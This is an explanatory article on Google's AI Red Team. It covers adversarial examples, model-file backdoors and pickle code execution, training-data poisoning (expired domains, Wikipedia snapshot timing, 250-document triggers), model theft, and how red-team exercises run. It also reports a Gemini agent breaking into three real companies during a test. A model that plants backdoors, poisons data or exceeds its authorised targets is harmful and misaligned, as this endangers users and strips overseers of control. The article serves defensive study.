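Recent attacks closely resemble both of Google's examples. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) used publicly available image models as surrogates to fool commercial systems about people in pictures. When shown an image of a woman next to an altered copy, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking all firmly identified them as two different people. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) reports that altered images also got past image moderation, the problem the social network faces in "Safe Image Uploads".

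These alterations are sometimes visible. In one picture from *Laundering AI Authority*, a figure resembling Elon Musk with a cigarette shows through, along with fragments of the words "Elon" and "smoke". Visible traces matter less to an attacker who only has to deceive a machine than to one who also has to get past a person. *One Attack to Fool Them All* cautions that its rates describe the models and settings it tested and do not show that every other model is equally vulnerable.

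Fabian and Crisp define adversarial examples as inputs that result in a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". An adversarial example is distinctive because somebody has searched for an input on which the model goes wrong. Determinism does not set it apart, because a classifier like the face matcher above has fixed weights and always gives the same score for the same pixels, whether or not the photo has been altered.

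The word fits models that generate text less well, because they usually choose each token partly at random, so the same altered image can lead to different descriptions on different attempts. *One Attack to Fool Them All* warns that repeating its experiments can give different results, depending on the provider's updates and the settings that control this randomness, and that even the same model name and prompt do not guarantee identical outputs.

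Attackers also can't be certain beforehand that an attack will work. The fast gradient sign method failed on about a tenth of the digits in the experiment above, and the attacker in Fabian and Crisp's own image-filter example has to try several pictures. They may have meant only that an adversarial example works again once the attacker has found it, which is a fair description of a fixed classifier. But for AI systems in general, Fabian and Rosenblatt urged red teams in 2026 to replace the "deterministic" mindset of traditional security, in which an exploit can be reproduced at will, with a probabilistic one. They also advised red teams to expect attackers to probe a model until they find the point where it starts to go wrong.

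## Attacks on the model itself: backdoors, data poisoning and theft

The other three attacks on Google's list, backdoors, data poisoning and theft, target the model itself. Fabian and Crisp point out that some of the six attacks need access to a company's internal AI systems, so only a malicious insider, or an intruder skilled enough to break in and work through the network, could carry them out. All three attacks on the model can happen that way, but each can also happen without the attacker entering the company's systems, in which case the company's own security controls offer much less protection.

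### Backdoors

Fabian and Crisp describe three ways to plant a backdoor in a model: adjusting its weights directly, fine-tuning it (training a finished model further, here for a malicious purpose), or altering the file that stores it. They distinguish attackers who want to run their own code on the computer of whoever uses the model from those who want to control the model's answers.

Some model files can run code because their formats store a call graph of the calculations to perform along with the weights. Someone who can edit such a file can add steps that have nothing to do with the model. In Fabian and Crisp's example, an attacker uploads a model to GitHub and claims that it rates the photos on your hard drive by how beautiful they are. When a user downloads the model and loads it in a machine-learning framework, the hidden steps install malware.

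An attacker can do this directly with pickle, a file format in Python, the programming language most AI researchers use. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and an instruction can call a function by name. If an attacker includes a call to the function that runs system commands, loading the file runs the attacker's command before the model has rated any photos. Formats that hold only numbers prevent this, but Fabian and Crisp warn that machine-learning frameworks are complex programs that often contain memory corruption bugs, so a file with no code in it may still be able to make the framework execute an attacker's commands.

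The second purpose needs no code. Fabian and Crisp imagine a language model fine-tuned to grade students' essays. Its developers took several precautions against prompt injection but forgot to restrict access to the model. A student finds it and adds a few rounds of fine-tuning so that it gives the best grade to any essay containing the word "Serendipity". Fabian and Crisp also mention an abuse detector that answers "SAFE" whenever a special token appears, regardless of the rest of the input.

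Such a change is hard to find afterwards because it consists only of slight shifts in a great many weights. Testing doesn't help much either, because a teacher who tries the grader on normal essays gets normal grades. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that standard evaluations can miss a backdoor for this reason.

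Fabian and Crisp conclude that a model's structure is effectively "code", even when it isn't represented that way, and needs the same protections as the software supply chain, meaning the outside components that go into a program. Careful software companies record who changed what, require a second person to approve each change, and attach a digital signature that stops matching if anyone alters the file. These practices would have exposed the student in the essay grader example, because the log would show a training run that nobody approved and the signature would no longer match.

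The comparison with code has limits, because nobody can review a change to the weights by reading it, as a colleague can with a change to a program. A log can therefore show who retrained the model and when, but not what the retraining did. A signature proves only that the file came from its author, and in the photo example the author is the attacker.

In May 2026, Google's threat intelligence staff reported on Google Cloud's blog that groups such as TeamPCP had begun to target AI through supply-chain attacks. An attack on the software around a model doesn't require a backdoor in the model, so the report supports Fabian and Crisp's advice about supply chains more than it shows that criminals are planting triggers like "Serendipity".

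### Data poisoning

An attacker can get the same result by tampering with the model's training data instead of the model itself. Fabian and Crisp therefore consider the data supply chain as important to AI security as the software supply chain. In "Serendipitous Good Grades II", the attacker gains access to the essays that the developers use for fine-tuning and inserts "Serendipity" into every one with the best grade, so the model learns to associate the word with a good grade.

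That form of the attack might be noticed. If every top-graded training essay contains the word, the model may start marking down good essays that lack it. A more careful attacker would add the word to a few bad essays, label those excellent, and leave the rest alone. In Souly and colleagues' definition, the attacker needs the model to behave normally whenever the trigger is absent.

In Fabian and Crisp's other example, "Poisoning at Internet Scale", developers train a large language model on articles from across the internet, and an attacker wants it to generate positive text about a certain politician whenever the name comes up. Without breaking into any system, the attacker buys expired web domains that used to carry articles about the politician, replaces them with more flattering ones, and waits for the developers to collect them.

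The idea of buying expired domains comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker could alter a training set and studied the consequences. Carlini and colleagues looked for ways an attacker could get the bad data in, and found two.

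The first, *split-view poisoning*, exploits the way people share very large image datasets. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, the maintainers usually publish only a list of web links with captions, and anyone training on the dataset downloads the pictures from those links. But domain registrations expire, and anyone can take over a name that its holder doesn't renew. The new holder can then serve any picture at the old address, so later users may download a different picture from the one the maintainers saw when they compiled the list.

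Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten such datasets, found the expired ones that were for sale, and ranked them by images per dollar. They calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of either LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, or the larger COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released the researchers could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

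The researchers also checked whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every request with a "not found" message, and counted the visitors who tried nearly all the links on those domains. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They then searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already tried such an attack, looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only match belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement.

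The second method, *frontrunning*, suits text. Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead offers full snapshots, which developers use to train language models. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit stays permanently in any snapshot that captures it. The snapshot software processes articles in numerical order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They estimated that an attacker with good timing could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. They made no edits themselves and expected rate limits and bans on the attacker's internet addresses to prevent an attack on that scale.

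Maintainers can stop split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Six of the datasets now do so. Checking the hashes also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as those a website has shrunk. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. The researchers suggested that Wikipedia counter frontrunning by taking snapshots of its articles in random order, or by delaying each snapshot and applying trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it.

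### How much poison an attacker needs

Fabian and Crisp write that an attacker may need to control only 0.01% of a dataset to poison a model, citing the expired-domain research by Carlini and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues took the number from Carlini and Terzis's *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), which concerns a different kind of model from the chatbot in the politician example.

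Carlini and Terzis, both at Google, attacked CLIP-style models, which learn from captioned pictures to place an image and its description close together in one space of numbers. These models can then classify a new picture by finding the nearest description. The researchers pasted a small checkerboard patch onto 300 pictures, gave them captions that fitted a label of their choice, and added them to a dataset of 3 million, so about 0.01% of the data was poisoned. When they put the same patch on other pictures, the trained models assigned the chosen label about half the time. In 40% of trials, three poisoned examples were enough to make a model misclassify one particular picture without any patch.

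The 0.01% figure was not a minimum, and the experiments behind it did not involve language models. Carlini and colleagues needed far less when they simulated a split-view attack on LAION-400M. Buying a domain gives an attacker control of its images but not their captions, so they searched the domains for sale for images with captions that already suited their purpose. By replacing 1,000 of these images in their own copy of the dataset, they got a model to mislabel a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter flag an innocent image as obscene, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

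Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published better evidence for language models in October 2025. Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. That would make large models harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. For a model with 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens of training data, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. They tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the training data grows.

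The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave each about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish. They trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models, including some trained on more or less clean text.

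The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. They regarded a rise of more than 50 as noticeable gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

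| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis: image-caption model | 300 images | 0.01% | Patch triggers the chosen label about half the time |
| Carlini and colleagues: image-caption model | 1,000 images | 0.00025% | Chosen image mislabelled 60% of the time |
| Souly and colleagues: language model, 600 million weights | 250 documents | 0.0035% | Trigger produces gibberish |
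| Souly and colleagues: language model, 13 billion weights | 250 documents | 0.00016% | Trigger produces gibberish |

For the largest model, that share is about one-sixtieth of the figure in Google's report. Clean text apparently does little to dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues point to evidence that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean data. Another likely reason is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so they don't contradict what the model learns from the poisoned ones.

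The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the number of clean training examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples largely determined how well the attack worked, and the amount of clean data made little difference. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

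These experiments fall some way short of the politician example, and the researchers say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. They chose gibberish, a crude behaviour, partly because they could measure it without further training, and they leave open whether subtler behaviours need more poison. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant. Earlier findings on that are inconclusive. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German on a trigger, and continued training on clean text slowly weakened the behaviour.

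In their review of earlier work, the experiment closest to the politician example is by Wan and colleagues (2023), who needed as few as 100 poisoned examples to make a language model treat a chosen phrase as negative. But Wan's team poisoned the instruction-tuning data, which is much smaller than a scrape of the web and which outsiders cannot add to simply by publishing something.

If Souly and colleagues are right that 250 documents are enough, an attacker's main obstacle is getting them into the training set, since anyone can write that many. Carlini and colleagues showed how to do that reliably. Souly and colleagues estimate that poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would contaminate about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. That is well over a thousand times the share that was enough to poison their largest model.

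### Model theft

Fabian and Crisp describe two forms of model theft: copying the file and imitating the model. In "Stealing the Model", the attacker phishes an engineer at a competitor, moves through the network to a colleague who works on the model, and copies it to their own server. None of these steps is specific to AI. But the weights contain everything the company paid to create, and they let the thief compute gradients for adversarial examples without a surrogate model.

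Fabian and Crisp say such attacks are already happening, and they link to a March 2023 news story about LLaMA, a Meta language model whose weights had leaked onto the internet. Meta had been sharing LLaMA with approved researchers, and somebody passed it on. The case shows how little a company can do once its weights are out, but it is poor evidence of attacks that use phishing and lateral movement.

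In their other example, "Model Inception", the attacker copies a model without breaking into the victim's network. A company sells access to a new model through a programming interface. The attacker sets up a website offering the same service, forwards each new question to the real model, and saves the question and answer. When a question resembles an earlier one, the site returns the saved answer and the attacker pays nothing. Once the site's customers have unknowingly supplied enough questions, the attacker trains a model on the saved pairs.

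This is a malicious use of *distillation*, an ordinary technique in which developers train a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. Fabian and Crisp link to Alpaca, which Stanford researchers built in March 2023 by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on about 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. LLaMA could already write fluent text, and the examples taught it to follow instructions. Someone starting from nothing would need far more examples, so imitation is most useful to a competitor that already has a decent model.

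An attacker can also recover part of the original exactly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), with a method that uses the last step of the model's calculation. There the model has condensed the prompt into a list of numbers, h, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W · h

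The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h has only a few thousand numbers. If h has length d, every possible list of scores is a weighted sum of the same d columns of W. In a toy model with five tokens and d = 2, an attacker who collects the five scores for each of two prompts will usually find that the scores for every later prompt are a weighted sum of those two lists. With a real model, the attacker keeps sending prompts until each new list is a weighted sum of earlier ones, and the number of independent lists at that point is d. The singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, then yields W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

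The researchers recovered this whole layer from two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries, and found that d was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also determined d for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its full layer would cost under $2,000. One layer is not enough to make a working copy of a model, and the attack depended on how much detail the interface revealed about the scores. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response.

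Most public information about attempts to extract Gemini's abilities comes from Google's own analysts. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's February report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), extraction attempts increased during 2025, and Google detected and disrupted attempts by private companies and researchers around the world. The group observes that stealing advanced technology used to require breaking into a company's network, whereas a customer of an AI service can try to clone some of a model's abilities through legitimate access. In a shorter post on the findings, Google (2026) called this "a type of corporate espionage" and expected other businesses with AI models to face it soon.

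The group describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. Gemini works through hard questions in an internal chain of reasoning and usually shows users only a summary. The full reasoning is valuable for training a student model because it shows the steps as well as the answer. The attackers tried to extract it by instructing Gemini to think in the same language as the user's input. The analysts inferred from the breadth of the questions that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. The group says Google's systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

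That is roughly twice as many prompts as Alpaca had examples, so they could have made a useful training set had the attack worked. But the group doesn't identify the attackers or say how many campaigns it found, and nobody outside Google has confirmed that the defence held. Its category is broad, covering academic researchers as well as commercial rivals. Google's terms of service forbid distilling Gemini without permission, whatever the purpose.

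Google Threat Intelligence Group also reports that it saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the hacking groups it tracks, including state-backed ones. Those groups used Gemini as a tool for research, phishing and writing code. This is only somewhat reassuring about the theft of model weights, because the most worrying thefts are the ones analysts don't detect.

### Where ordinary access controls fall short

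Fabian and Crisp conclude from their exercises that locking down systems and models "can significantly mitigate risk" from many attacks, and they single out data poisoning and backdoors. Such restrictions would help in about half of their own scenarios. If the developers had restricted access to the essay grader and the graded essays, the student could not have retrained the grader and the attacker could not have altered the essays. Tight limits on who can read the weights would make the phishing attack much harder. In the other three scenarios, which involve the photo-rating model, the politician and the copycat website, the attacker never needs access to anything private.

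The victim in the photo model attack can refuse to run files from strangers, but a company that trains on the web cannot lock down other people's websites. Hashes help when a trusted person saw the original picture, but Carlini and colleagues point out that no trusted original exists for a general crawl of the web. They suggest accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites, which would force an attacker to control many sites too. Filtering is hard when the poisoned text is 250 documents among hundreds of billions of tokens. Souly and colleagues cite a method from Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) that would make it harder still, because it teaches a model a secret response that never appears in the training text.

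Access control does not stop imitation through a paid interface, because the attacker is a customer with a valid account. The provider has to judge intent from the pattern of questions. Google Threat Intelligence Group advises companies that sell access to models to monitor for such patterns. It says that Google also closes accounts, takes legal action and has defences that can make a student model learn less from the answers. In its May 2026 findings on Google Cloud's blog, the group described middleware and automated sign-ups that give people anonymous access to premium models and let them cycle through accounts to get around usage limits. The group was writing about misuse in general, but a company that wanted 100,000 answers from a competitor's model could spread its questions across accounts in the same way, which would make the pattern harder to detect.

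## How the AI Red Team runs an exercise

The AI Red Team can seldom reach a realistic goal with a single attack. In an exercise it carries out several in a row, some from the list of six and some of them ordinary hacking, and each one brings it closer to something a particular attacker might want. Fabian and Crisp give the team four goals of its own:

- Assess what the simulated attacks would do to users and products, and find ways to make both more resilient.
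- Test the new AI detection and prevention capabilities that Google builds into its core systems, and look for ways around them.
- Use the results to improve detection, so that Google notices attacks early and responds properly, and give the defenders practice at handling a real attack.
- Raise awareness, so that developers who use AI in their products understand the main risks and the company invests in security controls where the risk justifies it.

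Besides finding flaws in AI systems, the team trains the defenders and tries to persuade managers to spend money, so it has to keep good records and write up its attacks well. At DEF CON in 2023, Brunner and colleagues described this work as four roles: adversary, sparring partner for the defenders, storyteller, and provider of data on how well the defences work across many exercises.

### Choosing the attacker

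Each exercise starts with a scenario, in which the team decides who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. Fabian said in a podcast interview, Swiss Cyber Security Days Talk's *Google expert reveals*, that his red teamers stick to this profile throughout. In a guide on System Overlord, Tomaschik also asks colleagues who request an exercise from the older Google Red Team which other products would get the attacker to the same result, and what the company would lose if the attacker succeeded.

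Even state-sponsored hackers look for the easiest path because, as Fabian pointed out on the podcast, they have something like a nine-to-five job, with bosses, targets and performance reviews. An elaborate attack on a model makes sense for them only if it is easier than, say, stealing a password. Fabian and Rosenblatt say that either can be easier, so they want the team to be able to do both kinds of attack.

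Fabian told Help Net Security in 2023 that threat intelligence on AI was still scarce, so the team added its own judgement of what attackers might target next. It also follows new research on attacks, including Google DeepMind's, and tracks where Google is adding AI to its products. The scenarios are therefore partly guesswork, and an exercise based on a wrong guess could test defences against an attack that never happens.

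The team then brainstorms ways for the attacker to reach the goal. Fabian said that in a traditional exercise, a red teamer who spots a possible weakness can usually start trying to exploit it right away, but an AI exercise often needs more research first. For example, a published attack may assume that the attacker has the model's weights or can send the model unlimited queries. The team has to find out whether the attack still works on a product where neither is true.

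### The rules of engagement

In March 2026 Fabian and Rosenblatt wrote that the team has few constraints on what it can target but strict rules on what it may do. It may attack only systems, services and devices that Alphabet, Google's parent company, fully owns and manages. That appears to rule out suppliers' servers and employees' own phones, although a real attacker might well start there. Red teamers may not coerce, bribe or threaten anyone, and Fabian said on the podcast that physical attacks are also forbidden.

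The red team also never accesses real customer data. If its members find a flaw that would let them read it, they take steps to avoid doing so. To keep the exercise realistic, they create synthetic accounts and attack those. In Fabian's example of an attack on someone's Gmail, if the imaginary victim lives in a certain country, the team asks somebody there to create the test account from a local internet address. The defenders use such details to decide whether an attack is real, so a carelessly made account would reveal the exercise.

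This rule must be especially awkward for attacks on AI, because extracting training data from a model trained on users' emails would reveal text that the red team may not see. A team could plant invented records in the training data and try to extract only those, but Google hasn't said how it handles the problem.

The rules also require a detailed log of everything that happens during an exercise. Fabian and Rosenblatt give three uses for it:

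- It leaves an auditable trail, which protects live systems and data and also the red teamers themselves.
- It lets the blue team distinguish the exercise from a real attack with confidence.
- After the exercise, the two teams use it to compare what the red team did with what the blue team detected and missed.

A log that makes the red team easy to identify could also spoil the exercise if defenders watched the red teamers instead of the network. The software company GitLab addresses this in the *Red Team Rules of Engagement* in its public handbook. Its incident responders do not proactively monitor the red team's laptops or private chat channels, but they may investigate them if an alert leads there. Fabian and Rosenblatt don't mention an equivalent rule at Google.

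### Getting in

When an attack on a model requires internal access, the Google Red Team may break in first to get it, as in Fabian's hypothetical example of the plasma globe and the backdoor. He described the real plasma globes in more detail on the podcast.

The red team had put a microchip into each globe so that a computer would recognise it as a keyboard. The chip "typed" about 150 characters in roughly a tenth of a second, enough to download and install malware. The team used LinkedIn to find employees who had recently reached five years at the company. It wrapped the globes as anniversary presents and sent them to headquarters, which passed them on. Android Authority reports instead that the team offered the globes to employees around the campus, but Fabian's account is probably more reliable, since he leads the team.

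Fabian estimated, as a rule of thumb for hacking in general, that only 5% to 10% of attacks succeed. At that rate, a red team would need an average of 10 to 20 attempts for each success, and an exercise with three difficult steps would take 30 to 60. He said that the team learns something about the system from every failed attempt. When the team finds a vulnerability, it has to write code to exploit it and check that the code has no harmful side effects, because the team isn't allowed to crash Google's systems. Often it then has to wait for somebody to click a link.

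### An invented exercise

Google doesn't publish its exercises, so the one below is made up. It combines two scenarios from Fabian and Crisp's report: the essay grader with poisoned tuning data and the phishing attack on a company's engineers.

Suppose Google sells schools a language model that grades essays. The red team plays a small criminal group that wants to sell top grades to students. The group writes convincing emails and knows how fine-tuning works, but it has no zero-day exploits. It aims to make the model give the best grade to any essay containing the word "Serendipity". Prompt injection would be easier, but the developers have defended the grader against it, so the group targets the model's fine-tuning data instead.

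Before the attack, the red team creates an imaginary school with imaginary students. It also limits the attack to a copy of the grader that no real school uses, and fills that copy's tuning data with essays it has written itself.

| Step | What the red team does | What the defenders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Emails an engineer a link to a fake sign-in page and captures the password | The email, if the engineer reports it; a sign-in from an unfamiliar computer |
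| Lateral movement | Uses the engineer's account to reach a colleague who maintains the tuning data | Searches and access requests that are unusual for this engineer |
| Poisoning | Adds "Serendipity" to 200 weak essays out of 20,000 and gives them the top grade | A large edit outside the normal process; files that no longer match their recorded hashes |
| Fine-tuning | Waits for the developers' next scheduled training run | Very little, because the run is routine and the model grades ordinary essays as before |
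| Use | Submits a poor essay containing the word from an imaginary student's account | Several weak essays with top grades and one odd word in common, if anyone compares them |

Afterwards the two teams compare the log with the blue team's records, because without the log they would know only that the attack had succeeded. Suppose they find that the unfamiliar sign-in on Monday set off an alert, which an analyst dismissed as an employee travelling, and that the edit on Thursday set off none. The analyst had the right information but misjudged it, so the blue team needs better instructions for such alerts. Nobody was monitoring the tuning data, so Google needs to start monitoring it.

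The defenders' best chances in this example came before the model had learned anything, and they needed no knowledge of AI to take them. Fabian and Crisp likewise report from the team's real exercises that defenders can detect many attacks on AI systems in the same way as traditional attacks.

### Reporting and retesting

The team writes up each exercise as an attack narrative, told from the attacker's point of view. According to Fabian's interview with Help Net Security, the narratives go to the detection and response teams, the owners of the attacked systems, and Google's leadership. Brunner and colleagues say that the narratives connect security risks to their effect on the business. In the invented exercise, a manager would probably act on an account of criminals selling grades to students, but might not act on a finding that the tuning data lacks monitoring.

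Fabian also said that Google applies the lessons to every product that can benefit, including those the team didn't attack. When a problem has no simple solution, the AI Red Team works with Google's research teams on new approaches. He said Google doesn't launch a feature if it can't do so safely, but he gave no example of a launch that a red team finding had stopped.

Fabian and Crisp recommend retesting systems with newly developed attack techniques, which may uncover weaknesses the team missed before. Another reason to retest, according to Fabian and Rosenblatt, is that an attack that does little harm today could become devastating later. For example, an attacker who takes control of an assistant that can only summarise emails can produce a bad summary. If Google later lets the assistant send emails too, the same weakness could let the attacker send out the user's private documents. Neither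 publication gives a schedule for retesting.

### The lessons of 2023

Fabian and Crisp drew several lessons from the AI Red Team's early exercises. They advise locking down systems and layering defences. They also write that an ordinary red team is a good starting point, but that attacks on AI quickly become complex enough to need specialists. They acknowledge that "some attacks may not have simple fixes". They don't name these attacks, but prompt injection is an obvious candidate.

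They also write that the exercises exposed potential weaknesses and helped Google anticipate some of the attacks it was now seeing on AI systems. Successful predictions would be the best evidence of the team's value, since the point of simulating attackers is to predict what they will do, but they don't say which attacks the team predicted or when. In his interview with Venables that month, Royal Hansen mentioned that the AI Red Team had worked with Trust and Safety to help prevent content abuse. This is the closest Google came to describing a real piece of the team's work, and Hansen gave no details.

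### What had changed by 2026

Fabian and Rosenblatt's article lists the same six attacks as in 2023, but with a different emphasis. They write that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can act. They say a model on its own generally doesn't interest attackers unless they want to steal its weights. Fabian and Crisp had given a similar warning in 2023. Three years later, Google had many more products in which a model could do things for its user, and the warning had become central to the team's work.

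Fabian and Rosenblatt say one of the team's most counterintuitive lessons is that attacks on AI resemble social engineering. The idea probably goes back to Fabian's 2025 RSA Conference talk, which the Cloud Security Podcast episode *EP230 AI Red Teaming* (2025) lists as "Lessons from AI Red Teaming – And How to Apply Them Proactively". The hosts had planned to ask him for the talk's most surprising or counterintuitive findings, and Fabian and Rosenblatt credit the episode as a source for their article.

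Persuasion works only some of the time, so a red team should report how often an attack succeeds. If a hidden instruction works on an assistant one time in twenty, an attacker who can try it 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%, of succeeding at least once, provided that the attempts are independent and nobody notices them. If Google's engineers cut the rate from 5% to 1%, the attacker's chance is still 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reporting the attack only as "fixed" or "not fixed" would hide this remaining risk, and the remedy might be to limit the number of attempts or what the assistant can do.

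The third change is that Google's red teams now use AI to attack. In 2023, Brunner and colleagues looked forward to moving from "artisanal" attacks to discovery with the help of machine learning. By March 2026, Fabian and Rosenblatt reported that Google was putting a lot of effort into AI-driven attacks, in part because real attackers were doing the same. In August, Fabian advised every red team to build its own attacking agent. A team can start by automating one part of an ordinary exercise, such as reconnaissance, and add another "subagent" with each exercise. Later it can connect the subagents through an orchestrator, a program that coordinates them, and run a whole attack without human operators. *KI gegen KI*, an article in the German trade publication IT-Administrator, reports that Google's Red Team is developing such an agent.

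Attacking with AI agents differs from attacking AI, because the agent's target may not use AI at all. It mainly tests speed. In the invented exercise, the red team took three days to get from the dismissed alert to the poisoned essays. Fabian expects that agents will often reach their goal before a human analyst has time to look at the alert. He lists questions that blue teams now have to answer, including whether they can tell employees' AI agents from an attacker's and whether their countermeasures have to wait for a person to act.

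It is unclear how many attackers already work this way. Digital Magazin's *Googles Red Team zerlegt agentische Angriffsketten* criticises Fabian's August post for giving no figures on observed agent attacks. Fabian concedes that there is little concrete intelligence on what attackers are building, and describes much of his account as prediction. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published in September, has more direct evidence, reporting that various attackers have begun to use agent tools such as Hexstrike and Strix. Mandiant belongs to Google, so this is not independent confirmation.

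Using AI agents as attackers also makes the rules of engagement harder to enforce. IT-Administrator reports that in May 2026, during an external test, an instance of Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies before stopping on its own. Human red teamers know that the exercise ends at the edge of Alphabet's network, but an agent pursuing its goal could cross that boundary before anyone noticed, so a red team has to rely on technical limits. The article says that Google gives agents only minimal permissions in its internal penetration tests.

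### The missing results

Google has described the AI Red Team's methods in some detail but has published little about its results. It hasn't said how many exercises the team has run, how often the blue team detected them, how many of the weaknesses Google fixed, or how long the fixes took. There is no public sign that anyone outside Google has audited the work.

Other security projects do publish figures. Gal, Hendrycks and colleagues ran a public competition in which people attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants submitted 1.8 million prompt injections, and more than 60,000 of them, or about 3%, made an agent violate its policies. Google has also been open about PageBreak, an AI agent its product security team uses to search the company's own web applications for flaws. According to IT-Administrator, PageBreak has found more than 500 cross-site scripting flaws, which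 let an attacker run code in another user's browser. By 4 September 2026, it had found only two such flaws in hundreds of applications built with Google's hardened web frameworks.

The results of red team exercises are harder to count than either of these. A cross-site scripting flaw either runs the attacker's code or doesn't, but a finding such as "an analyst misjudged an alert" is less clear-cut. Brunner and colleagues describe the team's data on Google's defences as qualitative, so Google may not have statistics that would mean much to an outsider.

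Researchers have also questioned how much an outsider can conclude when a company says it has red teamed its AI. At DEF CON 33 in 2025, Jessica Ji and Evelyn Yee of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described how much such tests differ. The testers may be experts or amateurs, with more or less time and access, and they may attack an early version or the finished product. Bozdemir, in *DEF CON 33*, reports their warning that results will remain isolated anecdotes unless testers report them openly and in comparable form. Bozdemir works for HackerOne, which sells AI red teaming.

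The warning applies especially to exercises like Google's. A successful attack proves that one path to the goal existed, but a failed one proves much less, because a different attacker might have had more time or started with a supplier that the rules put off limits to the red team. Google can use the exercises to decide what to fix next, but even complete records of them wouldn't show that a product is safe. Fabian and Crisp don't claim otherwise, and call red teaming only one of the tools that a company needs.

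The usual reply to demands for openness is that the findings have to stay confidential. Fabian told Help Net Security that the team couldn't speak about specific exercises, but he didn't explain why. Secrecy is easy to justify, though, because an attack narrative amounts to instructions for breaking into Google, and it stays dangerous for longer if the weakness has no simple fix. The exercises exist to help Google's defenders, who do get the results.

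Detection statistics could also mislead. Fabian says the red team has to keep improving to avoid detection because the blue team keeps getting better at catching it. If the blue team caught eight exercises out of ten one year and five out of ten the next, its defences might have worsened or the red team might have improved. A company that published its detection rate every year would also have a reason to choose exercises that are easier to catch.

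These are good arguments for keeping the narratives secret, but they are weaker against publishing the number of exercises or the share of serious findings that Google fixed within, for example, six months, since neither figure would help an attacker much. An outside auditor could also read the logs and narratives under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a judgement on whether Google follows up on them. Fabian gave a reason to involve outsiders when he said on Swiss Cyber Security Days Talk that he wouldn't trust any one company to find a perfect solution to AI's security problems, and that industry, government and academia would have to work on them together.

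## The Secure AI Framework and the role it gives red teaming

Google wrote the Secure AI Framework (SAIF) mainly for other organisations. It explains how anyone who builds or uses AI can secure it, and recommends red teaming as one practice among many. According to *Why SAIF?* on the framework's website, SAIF is an "externalization" of the framework Google uses for its own AI. Google does not appear to have published the internal version, so outsiders can't check how closely the two match.

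### What Google published in June 2023

Royal Hansen and Phil Venables, who announced SAIF, called it a "conceptual framework". They wanted governments and companies to share security standards so that AI would be "secure-by-default", meaning that customers would not have to turn protections on. The two also named four risks specific to AI: theft of the model, poisoning of its training data, prompt injection, and extraction of confidential information from the training data. Fabian and Crisp's list of six attacks, which followed in July, added backdoors and adversarial examples.

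Much of the advice is ordinary computer security, as Techzine's *Google’s Secure AI Framework democratizes responsible AI use* pointed out at the time. Venables said in Axios' *Google lays out its vision for securing AI* (2023) that basic measures could manage many of AI's risks, and that companies should get those right even while looking for more advanced ones. His view fits Fabian and Crisp's expectation that most attacks on AI systems will be ordinary computer crime.

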